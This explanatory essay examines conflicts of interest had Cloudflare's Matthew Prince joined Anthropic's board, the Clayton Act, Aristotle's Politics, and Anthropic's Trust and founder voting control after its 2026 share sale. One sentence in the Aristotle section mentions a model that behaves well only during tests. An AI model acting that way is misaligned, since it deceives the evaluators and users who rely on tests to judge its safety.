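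Recusal works well for an occasional contract but much less well when the conflict concerns the company's strategy, because a director learns about plans through budgets and casual conversation as well as formal votes. If Prince had been on the board in March 2026, he might have known that Anthropic was about to launch a product that could hurt Cloudflare. He could not have warned his colleagues at Cloudflare without breaking Anthropic's confidence, even though they relied on him to prepare the company for competition. Knowing about the launch could also have restricted his own trading in Cloudflare's shares, apart from sales under a plan he had already adopted.

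If Prince had held one of the Trust's four seats on a full Anthropic board of seven, each of his frequent recusals would have left three Trust-appointed directors and three elected by stockholders, and the Trust would have lost its majority for that vote. The trustees would have had reason to think about this before electing him.

A seat on Anthropic's board could also have hurt Cloudflare's business, even if it broke no law. Cloudflare's customers include Anthropic's competitors, who trust it with their traffic and security. Digiday reported that Prince often described Cloudflare as having "no dog in the fight" between publishers and AI companies. That would have been harder for him to say as a director of an AI company.

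### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

US antitrust law adds a separate restriction. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies if they are large enough, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. The ban is meant to remove an easy channel for competitors to coordinate or share plans, and the government doesn't have to show that they did either. A chief executive is an officer, so the rule would have covered Prince even if he had not been a director of Cloudflare.

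Holding both positions is itself the breach of section 8, so recusal does not cure it. The usual remedy is to give up one of the positions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) expected enforcement to remain high in 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the law's dollar thresholds every year. For 2026, the rule applies only if each company has capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly its net worth) of more than $54,402,000. The new thresholds took effect on January 16, according to Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026).

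The law also has exemptions for small overlaps. They depend on "competitive sales", which are one company's revenue from products and services that compete with the other's, measured over its last completed financial year. An interlock is exempt if any one of these is true:

- The competitive sales of either company are less than $5,440,200.
- The competitive sales of either company are less than 2% of that company's total sales.
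- The competitive sales of each company are less than 4% of that company's total sales.

If a change in the companies' business makes an interlock unlawful, a person who was eligible when chosen can generally stay for up to a year after the change.

### Applying the test to Cloudflare and Anthropic

Both companies were almost certainly large enough to meet the threshold. Cloudflare ended March 2026 with $4.2 billion in cash and securities, and Anthropic had raised far more than the threshold from investors. These figures don't measure net worth, but the threshold is low for companies of this size.

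Whether Cloudflare and Anthropic competed depends on the product. The clearest overlap was in running code for AI agents. Section 8 doesn't apply to two companies merely because one supplies the other, so hosting MCP servers and offering Claude to Cloudflare's customers would not trigger it by themselves. A dispute over crawling, in which Cloudflare acts for websites and Anthropic wants their pages, would not trigger it either.

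If that was the only overlap, an appointment in May 2026 would probably have been exempt. The exemption applies if either company's competitive sales were below $5,440,200 in its last completed financial year, which was 2025 for Cloudflare and presumably for Anthropic. Anthropic did not launch Managed Agents until April 2026, so it had no sales of that product in 2025. An earlier Anthropic product that did a similar job could change the answer.

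The exemption might not have lasted. At $0.08 an hour, Anthropic would reach $5,440,200 after selling about 68 million hours, equivalent to about 7,800 agents running continuously for a year. That is a modest number for a company with large businesses among its customers. If a regulator also counted what those customers paid for Claude itself, Anthropic would reach that figure much sooner. Sales in 2026 would count from the beginning of 2027, when Prince might have had to start planning to leave one of his posts.

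The second exemption would still have made the interlock lawful if Cloudflare earned less than 2% of its 2025 revenue from products that competed with Anthropic's. Cloudflare forecast revenue of $2.805 billion to $2.813 billion for 2026, an increase of about 30%, which implies about $2.16 billion for 2025 and a threshold of roughly $43 million. For 2026 the threshold is about $56 million. No public breakdown has been found of what Cloudflare earns from running agents.

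A regulator could also define the competition more broadly. Cloudflare charges developers for running AI models, mostly ones that anyone can download, on its own machines, and Anthropic charges developers for using Claude. If those services compete, Anthropic's competitive sales in 2025 were probably much too large for any exemption based on them, so an exemption would depend on Cloudflare's sales. Based on the public figures, section 8 did not clearly prevent Prince from joining the board in May 2026. Lawyers for both companies would have needed unpublished sales figures to be confident, and would have had to check again every year.

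### Mike Krieger and Figma

Anthropic had dealt with a similar conflict weeks before Prince's post. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer, was also a director of Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites. He resigned from Figma's board on April 14, 2026, with immediate effect. Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the securities regulator, did not attribute his resignation to any disagreement with the company.

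The timing of Mike Krieger's resignation from Figma's board suggests a conflict of interest. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board* (2026), The Information reported that same day that Anthropic's next model would come with design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Anthropic launched Claude Design three days later, according to Mishra's *Anthropic CPO exits Figma board as AI firm enters design space* (2026). Krieger had been on the board for less than a year. Throughout that time, Figma had been a close partner of Anthropic and had built Claude into its own products.

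In *Figma's Apple Moment; Allbirds' AI Pivot*, Peers compared the resignation to Eric Schmidt's departure from Apple's board in 2009. Schmidt was Google's chief executive, and Google was developing phone and computer software that competed with Apple's. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said at the time that Schmidt would have had to recuse himself from larger and larger parts of the meetings. The two companies were also partners, and the iPhone included Google's services.

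Krieger worked for the AI company and sat on its partner's board. Prince would have been in the reverse position, running the partner and sitting on the AI company's board. In both cases the AI company was moving into its partner's business, and one person would have had access to both companies' private plans. Cloudflare's overlap with Anthropic looks smaller than Figma's, because Claude Design was aimed at the centre of Figma's business and Managed Agents at one part of Cloudflare's. But Krieger was responsible for products, while Prince was responsible for his whole company and could not have handed the conflict to a superior.

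Krieger's case shows how quickly such a seat can become awkward, but it cannot explain Prince's decision. Prince told Stratechery in September 2025 that a handful of AI companies had invited him onto their boards and that he always said no. He did not name them, so Anthropic may have been one of them or may have approached him later. Managed Agents launched seven months after that interview.

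## Aristotle's Politics and Prince's earlier use of it

Prince was citing Aristotle in discussions of corporate power at least two years before his post about Anthropic, but he was talking about Cloudflare then. He did so on the April 8, 2024, episode of The Verge's technology podcast *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, where Patel asked him how Cloudflare had decided to stop serving three websites known for hate speech and harassment.

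### Prince on Aristotle and the rule of law

Few companies can absorb the largest floods of traffic attackers use to knock websites offline, so a site with many enemies may go down soon after Cloudflare drops it. This happened in August 2017 to the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had demeaned Heather Heyer, who died when a car hit counter-protesters in Charlottesville. According to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*, attackers took the site down as soon as Cloudflare stopped protecting it.

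Prince told Patel that the Daily Stormer decision had sent him back to his philosophy textbooks. He started with James Madison, because Americans usually begin such arguments with the First Amendment, but decided this was the wrong place to start for a company with customers worldwide. Madison led him to Aristotle and the rule of law. In Prince's summary, Aristotle thought a trustworthy government had to be transparent, consistent and accountable. People must know what the laws are, and officials must apply them evenly and be subject to them.

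Prince said that Cloudflare is not a government, but that more people use its network each day than live in any country. He thought large organisations could earn trust in some of the same ways as governments. He had earlier described Cloudflare's practice of showing all employees the directors' slides after each board meeting.

Prince did not name a work by Aristotle. The *Politics* does not list these three conditions together, but each has a rough counterpart there. Aristotle recommends handing over public money in front of all the citizens and depositing copies of the accounts with local groups (V.8). He wants citizens to audit their officials (III.11), and he values general laws because they aren't influenced by anyone's feelings (III.15). Prince fairly summarises these ideas in modern terms. But he used them to explain how a powerful organisation should behave, while Book III of the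 *Politics* is mainly about who should have power.

Prince made the same argument in earlier posts without drawing on Aristotle. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince (2017) put due process ahead of freedom of speech because he thought nearly every country accepts due process. He wrote that it means, at a minimum, that people can know the rules of a system they take part in, and that decisions are public and not arbitrary. He argued that legislators, courts and the police, unlike companies, have the political legitimacy to decide what content to restrict. Cloudflare was then handling about 10% of internet requests, and Prince warned that without a clear framework a few companies would largely decide what could be online.

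Two years later he dropped 8chan, a forum where the suspected gunman in a mass shooting in El Paso appeared to have posted a screed before the attack. Savov (2019) reported the decision in *‘Cesspool of Hate’* on August 5, 2019. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince described the rule of law as a way for governments to ensure their legitimacy, and said Cloudflare used it as a touchstone for its own policies. He added that commercial success did not give his company the political legitimacy to judge content. He also said that Cloudflare cannot easily be transparent with most people about its policies, because they never see a company like it at work.

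Neither post mentions Aristotle, so the only evidence that Prince was reading Aristotle in 2017 is Prince's recollection seven years later. The idea itself is well documented, though. In the Knight Foundation interview *Matthew Prince with Eric Goldman*, about twelve years after Cloudflare's founding, Prince called himself "probably a due process absolutist" and listed the three conditions he later credited to Aristotle.

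### One decision, several reasons

Patel pressed Prince on the fact that, whatever principles he cited, he alone had decided to remove the Daily Stormer. Prince accepted this. He had said much the same in 2017, when he told Business Insider that nobody should be able to knock content offline single-handedly. Cloudflare still had that power in 2022, when it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, the company regretted that there was no legal mechanism for emergencies and that it was therefore making the decision alone.

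Prince has also given several reasons for dropping the Daily Stormer. In his public post, he said the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. In an email to his staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he wrote that he had simply had enough of the people behind the site. He later told the Knight Foundation interviewer that a large customer had given Cloudflare an ultimatum to choose between them and the site. He also said the company had already concluded it would eventually have to remove someone and then explain why doing so was dangerous.

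These reasons can all be true. But even when Prince explained a decision at length, his first explanation left out something important, which is a reason not to read too much into the book he sent the Amodeis. There is no evidence that he pointed them to any passage in the *Politics* or told them why he chose it. His earlier remarks make it plausible that he had power and legitimacy in mind, but any link between the gift and a particular argument in the book is an interpretation.

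### Six constitutions

Aristotle wrote the *Politics* in the fourth century BC about the Greek city, or *polis*, a self-governing community far smaller than a modern state. It has eight books, and in the third he asks who should hold final authority in the city.

Aristotle defines a constitution as the arrangement of a city's offices, above all the office with supreme authority (III.6). He then separates rule for the sake of the ruler, such as a master's rule over slaves, from rule for the sake of the ruled. A trainer, for example, works for the good of the athletes and benefits from the exercise only if he happens to join in. Political office among free and equal people should work the same way, with citizens taking turns. He complains that people in his own time wanted to stay in office permanently because it was profitable.

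This gives him two tests, how many people rule and for whose benefit, and therefore six constitutions (III.7):

| Who rules | For the common benefit | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy, which serves the rich |
| Many | Polity | Democracy, which serves the poor |

Aristotle thus uses "democracy" for a corrupt form, in which the poor rule for themselves. He calls majority rule for the common good a "polity". In the next chapter he adds that wealth matters more than numbers, so rule by the rich in their own interest would still be an oligarchy even if they outnumbered the poor (III.8).

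Aristotle sorts constitutions by whom the rulers actually serve, so someone applying this to Anthropic would have to ask whom the people in control serve as well as how many of them there are. A single founder with most of the votes could in principle govern better than a large body of shareholders. Anthropic's legal purpose mentions the benefit of humanity, but that doesn't establish whom the people in control serve in practice.

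### The judgement of the many

Aristotle's best-known argument for wide participation is that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones (III.11). He compares them to guests who each bring a dish and together provide a better dinner than one host could pay for. Each person, he argues, has some share of virtue and good sense, and together they notice more. He says crowds are good judges of music and poetry because different people judge different parts.

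Aristotle doesn't extend the claim to every crowd, remarking that some are hardly better than animals. He concludes that ordinary citizens should elect officials and audit them afterwards, as he says the lawgiver Solon arranged in Athens, rather than hold the highest offices themselves. He warns that shutting them out completely would be dangerous, because a city with many poor people who have no place in its government is full of enemies.

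Aristotle considers the objection that only experts can judge experts. On that view, other doctors should assess a doctor's treatment, and voters are no better placed to choose an official than to choose a surgeon. He replies that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, a helmsman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the diner judges the meal better than the cook.

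This reply is perhaps the part of the *Politics* that is easiest to apply to an AI company. People who use a model at work, or whose work it changes, know things about its effects that its developers don't. The argument is weaker for dangers that users cannot see, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, because developers may know much more about these than users do.

### The best person or the best laws

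Aristotle then asks whether a city should prefer the rule of the best man or of the best laws (III.15). The case for the man is that laws are general and cannot cover every situation, just as a medical manual cannot suit every patient. Aristotle reports that even in Egypt, doctors could depart from the standard treatment after the fourth day.

Aristotle argues that law has an advantage over any person because it is free of passion. One ruler can lose his temper and judge badly, but it is hard for a whole body of citizens to do so at once, just as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one. A good king may also have worthless children, and Aristotle thinks that refusing to pass power to them would take more than human virtue.

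The next chapter (III.16) goes further, although Aristotle attributes much of it to opponents of absolute kingship. They describe law as reason without desire, and warn that giving power to a man adds something of the wild beast. They reject the comparison with doctors because a doctor usually has no motive to harm a patient, while officials often act out of spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated from the book, they argue, and doctors who fall ill call in other doctors because they don't trust their judgement in their own case.

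Aristotle thinks good laws should have final authority, and officials should use their own judgement only where general rules cannot settle a matter (III.11). He also thinks citizens can improve the law as they learn from experience.

This is the part of the book closest to what Prince had said about Cloudflare. He worried about a decision that depended on one person's mood, and wanted rules that people could know in advance. If he meant the gift as a comment on Anthropic, rule by law is a more likely theme than majority rule, though this is an inference from what he said about another company.

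### The mixed and middle constitution

In Book IV Aristotle turns from the best imaginable city to what most cities could achieve. He proposes the polity, which he now describes as a mixture of oligarchy and democracy (IV.8).

Aristotle gives three ways to mix democracy and oligarchy (IV.9). A city can combine both sides' rules, for instance by fining rich men who miss jury service, as oligarchies did, and paying poor men who attend, as democracies did. It can choose a middle point, such as a moderate property requirement for attending the assembly where oligarchs want a high one and democrats want none. Or it can take one feature from each, filling offices by election, which Greeks considered oligarchic, but without any property requirement. The mixture succeeds when observers can call the result either a democracy or an oligarchy and no part of the city wants a different constitution.

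Such a city needs people in the middle (IV.11). Aristotle thinks the very rich grow up unable to obey and the very poor grow up unable to command, which produces a city of masters and slaves. People with moderate property are more willing to listen to reason. If there are enough of them, they can join whichever side is weaker and keep the other from taking over.

Anthropic's divided board elections resemble this mixture in one respect. But Aristotle was balancing social classes that lived together, and he relied on a large middle group, while the Trust is a handful of people. The trustees choose their successors in a way closer to some oligarchies, where the men in office fill vacancies themselves (IV.5). This parallel is only partial, because those men qualified by their wealth and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

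Aristotle also gives an example of a ruler who gained from giving up power (V.11). King Theopompus of Sparta accepted new limits on the monarchy, including the board of magistrates called the ephors. When his wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited, he said no, because the power would last longer. A critic of founder control could cite this story, which fits the idea of a gift to two founders rather well, but nothing connects it to Prince.

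### The case for one outstanding ruler

The *Politics* also contains some of the most famous arguments for giving one person complete power. Aristotle imagines a man whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's (III.13). He argues that such a man would be like a god among men, and that treating him as an equal would be unjust. Laws exist for people who are roughly equal, so he would be a law to himself.

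Greek democracies dealt with such men by ostracism, a vote to send a powerful citizen into exile for a fixed period. Aristotle sees some political justice in removing people whose wealth or connections threaten the balance of a city, though he thinks it better to design the constitution so that the need never arises. But he argues that a city with the best constitution could not rightly banish someone for exceptional virtue or rule over him. The remaining option is for everyone to obey him willingly as king for life. After making the case for law, Aristotle repeats this conclusion (III.17) and extends it to a whole family superior to everyone else.

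A supporter of founder control could therefore quote the same book as a critic, and argue that a few people understand the technology and its dangers so much better than investors do that outvoting them would be a mistake. But Aristotle requires superiority in virtue over everyone else combined, so technical skill would not be enough. Later he says that rulers who differ from their subjects as obviously as gods and heroes do are not easy to find, so citizens should take turns ruling and being ruled (VII.14). The passages on the exceptional man describe what would be just if he existed, but give no method for checking an ambitious person's claim to be one.

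### Whether the arguments carry over to a company

On the first page of the *Politics*, Aristotle criticises people who think that a statesman, a king, the head of a household and a master of slaves differ only in how many people they rule (I.1), so he would probably also have objected to treating a chief executive as a small king.

Aristotle also explains why trade does not create a city (III.9). The Etruscans and Carthaginians had agreements about imports and treaties against wronging one another, but they had no common offices, and neither cared about the character of the other's citizens. He says a city exists so that its members can live well, and commerce is only one of the things it needs.

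Aristotle then writes that if people had come together only for the sake of property, the oligarchs would have a strong case, since a man who put in one part of a hundred should not have an equal share with the man who put in the rest. An ordinary company is very nearly that kind of association. On this reading, Aristotle supports votes in proportion to investment, at least inside a business, which makes him awkward to cite against investors. The plan for Anthropic's seven founders to hold 50.1% of the votes, described in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026), would need some other justification.

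Anthropic's public purpose weakens this argument, because its investors agreed to fund a company that does not exist only to make money. But if its purpose is to benefit humanity, the relevant community is far larger than any Aristotle had in mind. He thought citizens had to know one another's characters to choose officials well, and that a city could be too big to govern properly (VII.4).

Users are not citizens in Aristotle's sense either. He defines a citizen as someone who has a share in judging and in holding office (III.1), and says that neither living in a place nor having the right to sue there under a commercial treaty is enough. A paying customer of an AI company is in a similar position to someone with that treaty right, because the customer can sue over a contract but has no part in governing the company. Aristotle himself spent much of his life in Athens as a resident foreigner,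 without a citizen's political rights.

Customers who dislike Claude can switch to a competitor's model, while subjects of a city often cannot leave. Switching does much less to protect people who never chose the product, such as workers whose employers replace them with an AI system. For them the comparison with government is stronger, although they can also turn to an actual government, which can regulate the company.

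Directors and magistrates also answer to different people. A Greek official commonly faced an audit when his term ended, and in Athens any citizen could bring a complaint. Anthropic's directors answer to whoever elected them. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to make them balance the public purpose against profit, not the people that purpose is supposed to benefit. Aristotle's idea of an audit by the governed therefore points to a real gap in the directors' accountability, but the methods used in his cities can't simply be copied to fill it.

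Aristotle's "many" left out most of a city's inhabitants. He defended slavery on the ground that some people are slaves by nature (I.5), while conceding that many actual slaves were merely captives of war (I.6). He held that women can deliberate but that their deliberation lacks authority (I.13), and he excluded them from political office. His best city would also refuse citizenship to manual workers (III.5). His argument about the wisdom of the many was therefore about free men. Modern readers can extend it to everyone, though Aristotle did not, and doing so strengthens the reasoning about pooled knowledge.

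### Dario Amodei on concentrated power

Amodei had written about the danger of concentrated power months before Prince's post. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he warned that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and might not be mature enough to use it. He named AI companies among the possible sources of danger. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a political economy professor's critique of Anthropic, quotes him as writing that ordinary corporate governance was "unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies", because it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

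That sentence supports one premise of the comparison with a city. Amodei thought AI would give companies more power than the usual controls could handle, though he was not claiming that a company is a government. Prince had made a similar argument about Cloudflare's size.

A dispute with the US government the following month raised the question in a different form. In a statement published on February 26, 2026, Amodei refused to let the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. Critics could say that an unelected executive was overruling an elected government. A defender could answer that a supplier is entitled to decide what it sells,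 and that limits on what a government can do are part of the rule of law. Aristotle's arguments can support either view, since the critics' case depends on who has legitimate authority and the defender's on whether that authority has limits.

Axios had reported that a common view inside Anthropic favoured handing some human decisions to superintelligent AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei replied on X on November 25 that it was absurd to suggest he held such a view. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that limits might be needed on using AI too autonomously to build its successors,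 and that some uses might have to slow down so that people could adapt to losing jobs.

Aristotle's description of law as reason without desire is poor support for rule by machines, because he meant laws that citizens had made and could change, and he left hard cases to human officials. Amodei's November post is compatible with the *Politics* on this point, but it came six months after Prince's post and cannot have influenced the gift. The January essay and the February statement came before Prince's post, but there is no evidence that Prince was responding to them.

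Rejecting rule by AI also leaves open which people should control the companies that build it. The professor's critique, *The Enlightened Absolutists*, addressed this question by examining Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. It praised the constitution as thoughtful but objected that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. It compared Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose admirable values did not bind his successors. Aristotle had raised the same difficulty about the children of good kings.

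The essay's remedy was an outside board of five to seven members, with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and possibly the power to delay a model's release by 90 days. The Trust would not meet this standard, because the professor counted it among Anthropic's internal bodies. The essay acknowledged a serious practical obstacle: no outside body yet had the technical competence to evaluate the most advanced models.

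## Board seats and founder control after May 2026

Between June and December 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and its seven co-founders arranged to keep a majority of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Cloudflare proposed a change that would help its co-founders stay in control, and some of its stockholders sued to stop it. Nothing connects either plan with Prince's refusal.

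### New trustees and an empty board seat

The Trust had three members when Prince posted. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics, became the fourth. Kahn and Dina both date his appointment to July, while *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates it to June. July is the better supported date.

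Anthropic said in its notice about Bernanke that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". In 2023 it had mentioned only a vote of the trustees. Management therefore has an acknowledged say in who joins the body that elects most of the board, though how much weight the trustees give management's views is not public.

Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Although trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, the prospect of a senior job there could give them a reason to stay on good terms with management. There is no sign that this prospect affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

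On October 21 Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had taken one of the two open places. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he advises the US government on defence and technology. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had also advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI until that month and helped its members get access to models including Claude. Like Bernanke, he had long experience of running large institutions but had not made a career in AI safety.

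The latest known trustees are Shah (chair), Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one place vacant. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that in September Paul Christiano, one of the two safety specialists among the original five trustees, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

The board of directors still had only the six members who remained after Kreps left (the two Amodeis, Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) when loops listed them in early October, and no replacement for Kreps is known to have been announced since. The Trust added two trustees while it left the seat open, so it was evidently able to recruit, but it has not explained the delay.

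### The sale of shares

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Confidential submission lets a company receive the regulator's comments before the public sees the document. Anthropic must have been working on the draft in May, when Prince published his post. Companies often look for new directors before they list their shares, but there is no evidence that Anthropic approached Prince for this reason.

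The S-1 became public on October 26. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and trading on Nasdaq was due to begin the next day under the symbol ANT. Existing stockholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the initial offering, and Anthropic sold the rest. The offering totaled $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

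The sale closed on November 20. By then the banks handling it had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total reported by Anthropic (2026) to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price.

The public offering gave these buyers about 6% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes, which implies roughly 16.9 billion shares before the sale. Newly issued shares bring the total to about 18 billion, excluding a private sale that closed at the same time. At $83 a share, the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

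### How the founders reached 50.1% of the votes

Founder voting control is a share structure that gives founders most of the votes while they own less than half of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted such a structure to help protect Dario Amodei and the other co-founders from outside shareholder pressure. The article cited two people familiar with the matter and noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

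The Information published more details in a second article on September 24, which Dina summarised the next day. Each of the seven co-founders owned about 2% of Anthropic. The company was asking stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the seven a combined 50.1% of the vote on most corporate matters, but no additional claim on its profits.

With one vote per share, the seven founders' 2% holdings would carry about 14% of the votes, or slightly more because some of Anthropic's shares do not vote. The founders would have needed support from holders of another 36% to win a vote. The special share closes that gap by always carrying 50.1% of the general votes, or about 1.004 times as many as all other shares combined. If the other shares carry 10 billion votes, the special share carries about 10.04 billion, and its votes rise in proportion when Anthropic issues more voting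 shares.

The 2% figure looks slightly high. Using the S-1, Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares. Out of 18 billion, that is about 1.3% each and 9.3% for all seven. The earlier reports may have rounded up or used an older share count.

The special share carries 50.1% of the votes, and the voting ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%. The seven founders own roughly a tenth of those ordinary shares and can add their votes to the special share's. If all seven vote the same way, they have at least about 55% of the total.

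The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so their ownership is likely to shrink a great deal while their 50.1% of the general votes stays the same. If each gave away 80% of their Anthropic shares, the seven would be left with about 336 million shares, less than 2% of the company. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder could give away 98% and keep a say in how the special share votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control a majority of its general votes. If they had held only ordinary shares, every donation would have reduced their votes.

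The founders hold control as a group. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the company that holds the special share: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how the company votes. While all seven remain, a majority is four, so the Amodeis need at least two of the others.

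If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes, so the ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. Outside investors could therefore have real influence at Anthropic, but only when its founders are divided.

The special share expires once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The business press compared the plan with that of Palantir, a data analysis company whose three founders kept control through a similar class of shares when it listed in 2020. Dina notes that Palantir's founders must also keep a minimum stake.

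### What the founders and the Trust each control

Anthropic adopted the plan in its S-1. The company was to issue the special share, called Class F, immediately before the public sale closed, which dates the founders' majority to November 20. The result of the stockholder vote that Anthropic sought in September is not public, but by October the company was describing the new share as settled.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
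|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, as a single share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust, as a single share | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

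The founders' votes now determine who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control. Preferred stockholders used to fill one of those seats and had elected Razavi to it, but outside investors can no longer fill any seat against the founders' wishes. According to the September reports, the founders' seats grew from two to three, which the S-1 allows. Razavi may well have stayed on the board, but she would now need the founders' support to be re-elected.

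Under Delaware law, a merger or a change to the charter generally needs approval from the board and then from the stockholders. The founders and the Trust's directors, if those directors vote together, can therefore each block a sale of Anthropic that the other group supports. Holders of Class A shares cannot block a sale while the founders agree. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that these holders generally could not affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

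The change also made Kreps's empty seat more important. If the Trust has only three directors in office, the three elected by the founders can tie any vote that divides the two groups. If Dario Amodei's power to break ties survived the listing, the founders' side would win those votes until the trustees filled the seat.

It is less clear who has power over Anthropic's products. Popular AI reports that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the Trust can override the company's safety decisions, for example by stopping the release of a model. That is a broader power than the S-1 describes. The trustees can advise management, or choose directors who will overrule or replace it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker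 that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving a decision on a dangerous model to the board.

OpenAI's rules are more specific on that point. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee in the nonprofit parent can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker also notes that a formal power may have little effect in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

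### Arguments for and against Anthropic's structure

Anthropic says the structure protects its mission. It describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and also expects practical help from the trustees. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company better anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

A takeover is the clearest case for shielding a company from its investors. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter as an example. Even if its directors had distrusted Elon Musk as the owner of a public forum, he said, they would have had a duty to accept his 2022 offer because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. At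 Anthropic, a buyer would also need the founders' votes, which gives the company a second defence.

Investors have often accepted such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes, so the voting structure may not have caused the difference. The figures also measure returns to investors, not whether founders protect a public mission.

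Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the founders and the Trust together hold the real power. In her view, investors and the public either trust them to balance society's interests properly or do not. Frazier similarly called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He found the experiment fascinating but pointed out that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the Trust less independent.

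Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while the Class F share lasts. He thinks the Trust will take over once enough of them have left. The Trust's takeover follows from the rules, since the Class T share does not expire. The public stockholders would then elect three directors freely, and the Trust would still elect four.

Until then, he thinks the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote their Class E shares with them, as they probably would. The founders' new votes may also change the "failsafe" that Fried had praised. If the Class F votes count towards the required supermajority, nobody can now reach it without the founders, who start with just over half the votes. The failsafe, which guards against trustees who ignore investors, would then depend mainly on the founders and staff.

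This is a weakness if the main danger is that the founders will misjudge a risk, because only the Trust has the votes to stop them and they can help overrule it. It is less of a concern if the main danger is that investors will push for a reckless release, because the founders' majority takes away the investors' strongest means of doing so.

The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth weaken their personal incentive to seek a higher share price, but the price still determines how much they can give. It also determines how much Anthropic's charitable fund, which holds about 5% of the company, can give.

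On the November 10 podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita is an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights. Anthropic's structure offers only a partial answer because it gives a few people the power to accept lower profits but does not require them to use it.

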